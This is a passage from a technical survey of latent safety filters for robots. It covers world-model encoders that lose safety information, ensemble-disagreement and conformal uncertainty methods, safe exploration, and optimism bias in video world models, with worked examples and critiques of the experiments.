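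Large pretrained models could possibly take over the labelling. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested this on 500 simulated images, half of which showed a robot disturbing an object it had been told to avoid. The most accurate of 11 vision-language models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95 per cent of the safe images but only 56 per cent of the failures. Another model, RoboBrain2.0-32B, recognised 86 per cent of the failures but also labelled 64 per cent of the safe images as failures. When a failure is labelled safe, the safety value can be wrong for the states leading up to it as well, so these models are not yet good replacements for a person who spends a few hours labelling.

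### Transfer to other bags

Nakamura and colleagues also tried the Skittles filter on bags that were not in its training data. They replayed one recorded movement known to cause a spill and checked whether the filter stopped it. The filter worked with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a red bag on a black cloth instead of a wooden table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. With one of these bags, it began to intervene before the spill but did not prevent it.

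The researchers suspect that the encoder, a pretrained vision model, recognised all the bags as similar objects, but the dynamics model could not predict how a stiffer bag would move. The experiment does not establish this, because the classifier might have had trouble recognising spilled M&M's. The classifier could be tested on real pictures of spilled M&M's. If it recognised the spills, the fault would lie in the predictions. One replayed movement is also too little evidence to say how often the filter would work, even with the other Skittles bags.

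*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) extends the method to a walking robot, the Unitree G1, which must avoid obstacles. In such tasks, the forbidden region may change between rooms or users, and a filter with a fixed failure classifier would need retraining each time.

### Changing the constraint after training

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the constraint with a picture of what to avoid. If the picture shows sweets in the left corner of a table, the filter stops the robot from sweeping sweets there. The user can later swap in a different picture to allow the left corner and forbid the right one.

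To compare the current situation with the picture, AnySafe uses a small network called a projector. It converts latent states into a form in which similarity reflects the features that matter for safety, such as the positions of objects. The failure score is

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\text{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c)$$

where $\tilde z$ and $\tilde z_c$ are the converted versions of the current state and the user's picture, and $\text{sim}$ is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A state counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of −0.8, for example, every state with a similarity of at least 0.8 is a failure. The researchers choose the threshold with a separate set of labelled images.

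During training, the algorithm treats randomly chosen images from the recordings as forbidden outcomes and learns a safety value for each combination of state and image. It can therefore take a new image as the forbidden outcome without further training.

In a simulated car test with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe's safety policy avoided the forbidden region from 92 per cent of the starting states from which it could be avoided, compared with 91 per cent for a filter trained for one fixed region. AnySafe accepted 8 per cent of the unsafe and unrecoverable states as safe, while the fixed filter accepted 4 per cent, though Agrawal and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Without its projector, AnySafe accepted 48 per cent. The world model's latent states contained the car's position, but the raw similarity between them was a poor measure of how close the car was to the forbidden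 region.

When a real robot arm swept chocolates across a table, AnySafe nearly always kept them away from the region shown in the picture. It also handled a region between two of the regions for which the researchers had trained fixed filters. None of those filters recognised the new region as unsafe.

The outcome was easier to predict here than with the Skittles, because sweeping chocolates into a corner is an ordinary movement that becomes a failure only when the user forbids it. The training data could therefore include the movement and its effects before anyone had called it unsafe. The experiment is evidence that judgements of safety can generalise to a new constraint when the dynamics are already familiar. It also required detailed labels giving object positions from 300 trajectories, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's picture resembles images from the world model's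 training data.

Tabbara and colleagues replaced the picture with a written instruction such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, a controller steered the robot straight at the forbidden object. With the filter, the robot hit a familiar object in 26 per cent of runs and an unfamiliar one in 52 per cent. They trained the filter on the simulator itself, so errors in a learned dynamics model cannot explain the difference. A filter trained on correct dynamics can still fail to apply a familiar kind of rule to a new object.

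### Dangers the camera cannot see

All these filters assume that the latent state contains the information needed to judge safety. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested what happens when it does not. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. An infrared camera provided the failure labels. One filter received only colour images, and another received both colour and infrared images.

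The filter with infrared images lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour-only filter left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20. It often detected that intervention was needed, but its safety policy had not learned to prevent overheating by lifting the pan. In one recorded sequence, the colour-only world model even predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up while it stands on a hot disc, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it leaves. A filter that receives only these images therefore treats leaving as leading to failure and staying as safe. Since the safety value uses the action with the best predicted outcome, the safety policy learned to keep the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without looking burnt.

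Ordinary accuracy did not reveal how serious the problem was. A simple classifier judged the wax correctly in 87 per cent of colour images and 97 per cent of infrared images, which may look like a modest difference. But most images were safe, and when Kim and colleagues gave safe and unsafe images equal weight, accuracy was 63 per cent for colour and 98 per cent for infrared, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the safety label each kind of image removed:

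$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. The result was at least 22 per cent for colour images and 80 per cent for infrared images.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third world model to predict both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The colour images still revealed little about the current temperature, so the filter intervened earlier and at less consistent temperatures than the one with infrared input. The model had probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but could not determine how hot the wax was. An extra sensor during training can therefore improve predictions of what actions do, but it cannot replace a measurement that is missing during use.

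In a second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the camera could see a spill only after it had happened. The colour-only model recognised spilled rice almost perfectly, but for more than half of the movements that caused a spill, it had predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent. A model with a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which gave information about whether the bottle was full, made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

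The researchers then adjusted each model's alarm threshold so that only about 12 per cent of spills should get through. With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed the harmless pouring movement in 30 of 50 trials, but the colour-only filter allowed it in only 9. The lower threshold reduced missed hazards, but it caused false alarms in the colour-only filter, which could not distinguish the two bottles.

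### When the encoder discards the danger

A world model can also lose information that the camera recorded. Its encoder compresses each image, and training the model to predict accurately does not guarantee that the encoder keeps the details relevant to safety.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give the example of a cart balancing a pole while moving along a track. The cart fails if it leaves the track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast the angle is changing. Two runs begin with the pole in the same position but the cart in different positions. The pole moves identically in both runs, so the latent states and actions are also identical. Yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds.

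No classifier that receives only the latent states and actions can tell these runs apart, whatever its size or training data. Checking the world model's predictions doesn't help either, because the model can predict the pole perfectly. The paper proves that a system can exist in which every such check fails. In that system, the hidden quantity never affects the latent state but keeps growing, and safety falls as it grows. If hidden differences shrink over time, a fixed extra safety margin can be enough.

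The researchers also trained 60 small encoders on the cart problem. Half of them were also trained to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This reduced the average error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6 centimetres, but the latent dynamics model's prediction error was slightly higher on average. Low prediction error therefore does not prove that a latent state contains the information a safety filter needs.

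### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

Latent states rarely match exactly in real data because they consist of many continuous numbers. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. A recorded action counts as a hazard if braking afterwards could not prevent a collision, or if a collision happened during the action. The overlap is the share of safe actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard.

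Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse all ten hazards only by refusing everything in cells B and C. It then also refuses $30 + 20 = 50$ safe actions, so the overlap is 50 per cent. No filter of this kind can do better without accepting a hazard, and refusing exactly these two cells achieves the minimum. The same argument works for any number of cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, the minimum share of safe actions refused is

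$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

The bound requires the filter to refuse every recorded hazard, even a rare one. If the filter could accept the single hazard in cell B, it would refuse only 20 per cent of the safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, but this would not show how well the filter could judge new actions. The measure is therefore useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution. A classifier that can make different decisions within a cell may do better than the bound.

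Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three filter designs in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball towards a goal, and a block, visible in the camera images, stood in a different place in each episode. For the first design, the researchers trained a classifier on the latent state of an existing world model. For the second, they added the safety labels to the world model's training. For the third, they left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They set each filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 per cent of all hazards.

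They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Scene pairs judged correctly | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the existing latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 39% |
| Labels added to world-model training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% | 32% |
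| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% | 72% |

The existing world model's encoder had removed almost all information about the block. The two scenes in a pair produced nearly identical latent states, and the classifier's scores for them differed by at most 0.00016, so the coarse cells do not explain the failure. A shortage of unsafe examples does not explain it either, because 17 per cent of the recorded actions were hazards. Training the same classifier on more labels would not have restored the missing information.

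The filter on the existing latent state met its overall target and accepted about 2 per cent of hazards, but it accepted 15 per cent of those caused by the block. The overall rate hid this danger because most hazards involved the maze walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position and speed.

Without any filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 37 per cent of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 per cent with it hitting the block. The separate safety encoder kept the same success rate and reduced wall collisions to 6 per cent and block collisions to 1 per cent. The other filters had fewer wall collisions, partly because they often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

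The comparison covers one maze and one kind of world model, and the researchers trained each of the two less successful encoders only once. A different way of adding labels to the world model's training might work better. The refusal rates also depend on how well the classifier learns. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the complete true state, which contained all the relevant information, it refused 26 per cent of safe actions, compared with 16 per cent for the separate encoder. The scene pairs are stronger evidence of what each encoder kept, because only the block changed.

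A separate encoder can recover the block because the camera images show it. It could not recover the temperature of the wax or the contents of the opaque bottle, which the images do not show, so those cases need another sensor or a more cautious filter.

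## Experiments on whether a model can detect its own ignorance

A filter that is cautious everywhere prevents useful work, so it needs a way to identify where caution is necessary. One proposal when unsafe data are missing is to treat a state as unsafe whenever the model is uncertain about it. If no recording shows a fall from the platform, the model should be uncertain about steps over the edge, and a filter that rejects uncertain steps would keep the agent from stepping off. This works only if the model's uncertainty is high wherever a wrong prediction could hide a danger.

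### Disagreement between networks

Most of these methods estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state. The networks start with different random weights, so before training they give different predictions for the same state and action. Training makes their predictions similar where there are recorded outcomes, but does not constrain them far from the data, where they usually still differ. The size of the difference is therefore an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce.

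A good score should ignore randomness in the environment itself. A ball dropped on rough ground may bounce left or right however many drops the networks have trained on, and every network should then predict the same wide range of outcomes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a score called the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the whole predicted distributions. For two networks that predict a single quantity with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means $\Delta$ apart, it becomes

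$$u = \ln 2 - \ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}\right)$$

The score is zero if the means are equal, however large $\sigma$ is. It rises to 0.12 when the means are one standard deviation apart and to 0.68, close to its maximum of 0.69, when they are four standard deviations apart.

This formula doesn't include the true outcome. Two identical networks would score zero everywhere, even where neither had any data, and networks will be identical if they start from the same weights and see the same examples in the same order. Seo and colleagues therefore gave each network its own random starting weights, using ten networks for a simulated car and five for robot arms. Different starting weights still don't guarantee different predictions. If all the networks predict that the platform's floor continues past the edge, the score is close to zero where the agent falls.

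### Counting uncertain transitions as failures

The filter that Seo and colleagues built, called UNISafe, is a latent safety filter with a second way to fail. A failure classifier gives each latent state a score $\ell(z)$, as before, and the ensemble gives each transition an uncertainty $u$. The new safety margin is

$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest uncertainty allowed and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, a state that the classifier scores at 0.8 still counts as a failure if the transition into it has an uncertainty of 0.5, because the margin is then −0.2. The reachability calculation works backwards from both kinds of failure, so a state can also count as unrecoverable because every way out of it is unfamiliar.

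The score has to apply to the transition, because a world model can predict a familiar state from an unfamiliar input. In one example, a simulated car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the world model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A check on the predicted state alone would have found nothing unusual.

The researchers chose $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on recordings held out from training. For each recording, they found a value that exceeded the uncertainty at all but a small share of steps. They then set $\epsilon$ at least as high as most of these values. With 99 recordings and a target of 95 per cent, $\epsilon$ would be the 95th smallest value. This limits false alarms on new movements of the same kind, and the same guarantee would hold if random numbers replaced the ensemble's scores. It does not limit missed hazards, because the held-out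 recordings contain no unfamiliar transitions.

The first experiment tested whether the score detects danger, using a simulated car that had to stay within a strip. The training data were 1,000 trajectories that never left the strip. UNISafe accepted 93 per cent of the safe states and rejected 95 per cent of those that were unsafe or unrecoverable. These rates depended heavily on the threshold. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of dangerous states rejected to 43 per cent. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that share to 96 per cent but reduced the share of safe states accepted to 85 per cent.

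The system labelled unsafe states correctly without having seen any, because the safe trajectories covered most of the strip and the edge of the data was therefore roughly the edge of the safe region. Since the score measures where the data end, the filter would probably also have rejected the left half of the strip if the car had never visited it.

The second experiment used a harder version of the task in which a simulated arm removes a block from between two others. The training data were 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and the researchers tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

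| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a score that does not separate out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The filter trained only on successful runs could recognise failures only by their unfamiliarity. Runs with this filter failed about as often as runs with the filter that used only known failures, and with 1,000 runs each, the gap of two percentage points could easily be chance. Combining both sources reduced failures to 20 per cent, so on this task uncertainty was more useful as an addition to failure data than as a replacement for it. The cruder score in the last row prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

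Seo and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. Of the 720 training trajectories, 90 were failures, which can include only a few of the ways a tower can collapse. When they replayed 50 recorded movements that had brought the tower down, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter without an uncertainty score. It still let a person steering the arm make the careful tilting movements the game requires. Because the training data included failures, the experiment is evidence that a filter can generalize from some collapses to others, but not that one can be built from safe data alone.

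### Letting the permitted region grow

A filter that rejects everything unfamiliar never learns whether the unfamiliar states were safe. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, address this by retraining the filter as data arrive. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats three steps:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven dynamics models on all the data so far and marks the states and actions where the remaining uncertainty is low.
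2. In imagined trajectories, it trains a filter to stay inside this region and to avoid failures. Each step inside earns one point, and leaving costs 100 points, whether through a fall or through uncertainty.
3. It trains a control policy behind the filter and collects new data in the environment, which enlarge the region for the next round.

Dyna-SAuR was tested on a cart that had to carry an upright pole almost to the end of its track, and on a simulated two-legged walker. None of the ten training runs with the cart had more than one failure. On both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures in total than the other methods tested.

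The researchers also checked directly whether low uncertainty meant accurate predictions. For five successive models from one run on the cart task, they compared predictions with the simulator at 13,122 states, using 32 actions in each. The prediction error was below 0.01 for every state and action inside the permitted region. The region where the model was accurate was considerably larger than the permitted one, so the filter raised false alarms. This is good evidence for the ensemble score in a system with four state variables and unchanging physics.

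The failure counts omit the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. The cart needed 30,000 steps of this data, while the walker needed four million because its model had to be accurate for many combinations of the walker's six joint actions. The permitted region also grew less in the walker's 17-dimensional state space, which Eisele and colleagues see as a limitation.

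ActSafe, which As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) introduced, deliberately seeks out uncertainty. In each episode, it chooses the policy $\pi$ expected to visit the most uncertain transitions, subject to a limit on cost under every plausible dynamics model:

$$\max_{f \in Q} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Here $Q$ is the set of plausible models, $J_c$ is the expected total cost of constraint violations in an episode, and $d$ is the budget. The agent can therefore explore a movement whose details are uncertain if all the plausible models predict a cost within the budget. As and colleagues prove that this exploration is safe with high probability if the dynamics are smooth, the agent starts with a set of safe policies, and $Q$ contains the true dynamics. The proof relies on the kind of norm bound that Fiedler and colleagues found engineers could not derive.

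With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of learning on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. A version that planned with the average prediction instead of the worst plausible one violated the constraints. For tasks with camera images, the researchers replaced the worst case with a penalty proportional to ensemble disagreement and tuned the penalty's size, so the theorem no longer applies. This version had far fewer violations than the alternatives, and in three tasks with sparse rewards it exceeded its budget only once. However, the budget allowed 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode, so an agent could collide with things and still count as safe. The agent also had 200,000 warm-up steps in which violations carried no penalty.

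*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor called SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy already known to be safe. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the budget, it switches to the cautious policy before taking the action. For example, ignoring discounting, if 15 units of a budget of 25 have been used, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 8 but not one with an estimate of 12. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, and in five training runs with a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tyres. Its safety depends on the cautious policy as well as on the uncertainty estimate, so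 these results are not evidence that disagreement alone is enough.

### When all the networks make the same error

Cao and Bansal tested disagreement more severely by adding a slippery patch to a simulated car's arena. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the patch and its speed increased by half, and the score stayed below the threshold until the collision. They then mapped the score across positions and headings and found no noticeable difference between the patch and the rest of the arena.

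A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the true next state is $f$, and network $k$ predicts $f + b + e_k$, where $b$ is an error that all the networks share and $e_k$ is an error of its own. The difference between two predictions is

$$(f + b + e_j) - (f + b + e_k) = e_j - e_k$$

An error that all the networks share cancels when their predictions are compared, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. If three networks predict that the car will move 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 centimetres and it actually moves 7.5, they differ by at most 0.2 centimetres while each is wrong by at least 2.4. A hundred networks trained on the same recordings would give much the same result.

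The networks made the same error in this experiment because they had all learned from recordings in which the car moved at its normal speed. Their predictions were right at that speed. Disagreement between networks can reveal that a state and action are unlike the training data, but not that familiar actions now have different results. It also cannot reveal the weak floor panel, which looks like floor that the agent has crossed many times. Networks that share an encoder will agree about two situations that the encoder cannot distinguish, because they all lack the information it omits.

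In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another cause, which operates even when the environment has not changed. They studied the type of latent world model used in Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning method that UNISafe builds on. They generated imagined 50-step trajectories in four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each, and executed the same actions in the simulator to measure the true error. In trajectories that started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen in those from familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

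Berger and colleagues suggest that the latent model pulls imagined trajectories back towards regions with plenty of training data. There, the networks agree about each next step, although the real system is somewhere else. The models also predicted too much reward, possibly because their training data contained many successful movements. A similar pull towards safe states would make imagined trajectories look safer than the real ones. In a comparison model that predicted joint positions and speeds directly, errors led to unstable predictions and high disagreement. This may partly explain why the ensemble score was so reliable for Dyna-SAuR, which uses the same kind of input.

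UNISafe is partly protected against this effect because it treats a single uncertain transition as a failure, regardless of what follows. It can therefore reject a trajectory as soon as the trajectory leaves the region covered by the training data, which is when Berger and colleagues found disagreement to be informative. However, if the uncertainty of that transition falls just below the threshold, the later steps may not trigger a rejection either.

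### Measuring the error as it happens

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the prediction error itself. Each time a new camera image arrives, the filter records the distance $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ between the observed and predicted latent states. It then uses adaptive conformal inference to convert the recorded errors into a radius. The uncertainty set contains all latent states within that radius of the next prediction, and the filter evaluates the proposed action by the lowest safety value in the set.

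Ordinary conformal prediction would choose a fixed radius that covers, say, 80 per cent of past errors, and this would be too small once conditions changed. The adaptive method adjusts the percentage after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share of errors outside the radius, $m_t$ is 1 if the latest error was outside and 0 if it was inside, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. The next radius covers a share $1 - \alpha_{t+1}$ of the recorded errors. For a simulated arm, the researchers used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. An error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the set, and an error inside raises it by 0.01. The two changes balance when one error in five is outside. Starting from 0.2, five errors in a row outside the radius bring $\alpha_t$ to zero, and the radius reaches its maximum.

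The maximum is necessary because latent states far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible situation. Cao and Bansal set it using errors from held-out trajectories. The filter starts each run at the maximum because it has no recorded errors yet, and it becomes less conservative if the predictions prove accurate.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated arm, the limit is 30 per cent of steps over a long run, or 47 per cent over 100 steps, and it holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is a weak assurance of safety, because the error could still exceed the radius at a safety-critical step. The proof also assumes that the run resembles the held-out trajectories, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery movements. Cao and Bansal say that the method offers no formal safety guarantee.

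In the car experiment, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery patch. The uncertainty set grew, the lowest safety value in it fell, and the safety policy steered away from the obstacle in time.

With no added disturbance, the new filter had the fewest failures in the simulated arm's task with the globe and the vase, and it succeeded about as often as the others. When the researchers changed the world model's time step or delayed its camera images, the new filter succeeded most often, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe avoided failures by classifying so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The same disagreement score was too low on the slippery patch and too high for much of the arm's work, so adjusting its threshold in one direction would not fix both problems.

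In the tomato-throwing test, which used a real arm with a dustpan, the researchers replayed 20 successful and 20 failed movements with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under ordinary conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number of failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the world model received camera images ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one. In the delayed run that Cao and Bansal examine closely, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

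These results fit the explanation that the networks share errors. The networks disagreed about the jerk because it was an unfamiliar action, but agreed about the delayed images, which were ordinary images paired with the wrong moment. Twenty recordings per condition are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the contrast between the two disturbances is informative. The experiment does not show that measured error can replace unsafe data, because 150 of the 500 training trajectories were failures.

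### Errors that appear too late

The new filter can respond only after a prediction has been wrong, so the error has to appear while the system can still avoid an unsafe state. On the slippery patch, the error appeared early enough because the car moved faster than predicted as soon as it entered, some distance from the obstacle.

The agent sliding towards the edge of the platform at 2 m/s may detect its model's error too late. Suppose only the last 3 metres of floor are wet, and the agent needs 2 metres to stop there. Its dynamics model was learned from recordings on dry floor, where it can stop within 1 metre. While the agent slides without braking, it moves at the same speed on both surfaces, so every prediction is correct and the uncertainty set stays small. If the filter starts to brake 1.2 metres from the edge, the first error appears when the agent slows down less than predicted. The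 state became unrecoverable 2 metres from the edge, 0.8 metres before braking began, so widening the uncertainty set cannot prevent the fall.

The delay in adjusting the radius can add to the problem. If the filter reaches its maximum radius only after five wrong predictions, and it runs 15 times a second like the one on the real arm, the agent travels another 0.67 metres before then. A larger $\lambda$ shortens the delay but makes the radius less stable. Even an immediate response would not help with the weak floor panel, because the first wrong prediction is the one that misses the fall.

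The wet floor is less hopeless, because briefly testing the brakes 3 metres from the edge would reveal the error while the agent still had room to stop. Exploration guided by disagreement would probably not include that test, because the networks all make the same predictions about braking. An engineer would have to plan it in advance.

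## Tests of pretrained world models on actions that should fail

Engineers can also test a world model itself by giving it actions that should fail and checking whether it predicts the failure. These tests matter most for large video world models, whose training data often contain few failures.

Most of the dynamics models described so far learned one task from recordings of one environment, such as an arm handling a bag of sweets. Large video world models start from much broader data. Prophet, the two-billion-parameter model introduced in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, began as a pretrained video generator. Its developers trained it on more than 31 million trajectories sampled from recordings of many robots, then adapted it to particular robots and tasks with smaller datasets.

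A small latent model predicts compressed states that people cannot inspect directly, while a video model generates pictures that a person can watch and judge. Wang and colleagues warn that a realistic picture can hide errors about causes and physics. Video models are slow. One with 14 billion parameters took about three and a half minutes per clip on a data-centre processor, too long for a filter that checks actions many times a second. Developers therefore use these models mainly to train and evaluate robot policies. If the model shows a bad action succeeding, a policy trained inside it can learn to take that action.

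Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, point out that successful demonstrations dominate robot datasets, and that failures are sparse, filtered out or missing. They define optimism bias as the share of failing actions for which a model predicts success:

$$OB(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\hat v, g) \mid Y(v^*, g) = 0\,\right]$$

Here $\hat v$ is the video that model $W$ predicts for an action, $v^*$ is what would really happen, $g$ is the goal, and $Y$ is 1 if the goal is achieved and 0 if not. If a model's videos show success for 30 of 40 actions that really fail, its optimism bias is 0.75 and its failure preservation is the remaining 0.25. When failing at the task is itself unsafe, as when a robot drops a porcelain cup, optimism bias is the rate of missed hazards caused by wrong predictions.

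### Turning a successful action into a failing one

Yang and colleagues started from recordings of robots succeeding at tabletop tasks, such as the humanoid GR-1 putting an apple in a crate. They kept the first image of each recording and altered the motor commands in six ways.

| Alteration | Change to the commands | Intended failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | Halve the left-hand commands from 40% of the way through | The object slips |
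| Early release | Cut the left-hand commands to 2% between 40% and 80% | The object falls in mid-air |
| Carry slip | Shift the left-hand commands earlier by a quarter of the sequence | The hand opens too soon |
| Oscillation | Add a wave to both arms between 25% and 70% | The hand cannot grasp firmly |
| Wrist tilt | Turn both wrists by 0.8 radians (46°) between 15% and 85% | The hand meets the object at a bad angle |
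| Overshoot | Enlarge the left-arm commands by 30% between 10% and 75% | The hand misses the object |

Each task received the weak grip, the early release and one of the other four alterations. The researchers designed the alterations to guarantee failure, but they do not report carrying them out. A weak grip might still hold a light object, and four of the alterations would not affect a task performed with the right hand. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) executed the same kinds of alterations at several strengths in another simulated setting, and most attempts still succeeded. Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore have been correct.

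Six of the 12 model configurations take motor commands as input. The other six take written instructions, so the researchers put each alteration into words. The prompt for an early release describes the robot letting go of the apple before reaching the crate, so a model only has to illustrate that failure. A robot's controller would not supply that description. Other prompts do not clearly describe a failure. In the wrist-tilt example, the robot moves the awkwardly held apple to place it on the shelf, and in the overshoot prompt, it corrects its position to grasp the object, so a video of success would follow either prompt faithfully.

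### Results for 12 configurations

A vision-language model, InternVL3-78B, judged the results by comparing each model's video for the altered action with the same model's video for the original action, using seven frames from late in the clip. A case counted as biased if the object was in much the same place or condition in most of the frames. For models with written instructions, the judge received a more lenient prompt about whether the robot was doing roughly the same thing.

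To check the automated judges, people annotated 906 generated videos across the benchmark. Annotators assessing optimism bias answered 18 questions about each video, including whether the altered action had changed the outcome. The optimism-bias judge agreed with them in 88 per cent of clear cases. However, it flagged only a third of the Happy Horse videos that people had marked as biased, so that model's score below is probably too high.

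In the table, object consistency is the share of frame pairs in which the main object keeps a plausible shape, size, material and colour. "B" stands for billions of parameters, and "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the GR-1 robot.

| Model | Input | Object consistency | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 21% | 14% | 49% |
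| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 39% | 18% | 13% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 43% | 92% | 23% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 53% | 92% | 13% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 31% | 68% | 18% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 30% | 54% | 15% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 10% | 76% | 31% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 52% | 58% | 87% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 65% | 92% | 56% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 92% | 96% | 56% |
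| WanX | Text | 77% | 70% | 46% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 86% | 100% | 36% |

Nine of the 12 configurations preserved fewer than half of the failures. The percentages suggest about 39 test cases per model, so each case changes a model's score by about 2.6 percentage points. Groups of cases also share a starting scene. Small differences between models could therefore easily be due to chance.

Models that produced good-looking video did not always predict failures faithfully. Kling kept objects consistent in 86 per cent of frame pairs and completed every normal task, but it preserved only 36 per cent of failures. The correlation between object consistency and failure preservation was −0.65 among the six configurations that take commands and only 0.14 among the six that take text. Six configurations are too few for a reliable correlation, but these results do not support choosing a model for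 safety by its video quality.

Increasing model size did not help either. In all three families with a 2B and a 14B version, the larger model preserved fewer failures. For DreamDojo the number fell from about 19 cases to 5, but the other two drops were small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence against relying on scale to fix the problem, but weaker evidence that scale makes it worse.

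### When a matching video does not show success

The judge's test differs from the formula because two videos can match without either showing success. If a model fails at the normal task and its video for the altered action looks the same, the judge still counts the case as optimism bias.

DreamDojo 14B and DreamDojo-GR1 14B both have a measured bias of 87 per cent, but probably for different reasons. DreamDojo-GR1 completed 92 per cent of normal tasks. If that rate also holds for the scenes in the bias test, at least $92 + 87 - 100 = 79$ per cent of its altered videos match a video of success, which is optimism in the sense of the formula. DreamDojo without the extra training completed only 18 per cent of normal tasks, so by the same reasoning between 5 and 18 per cent of its altered videos match a video of success. Most of its measured bias is insensitivity to the action, which would also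 make it useless for choosing a safe action.

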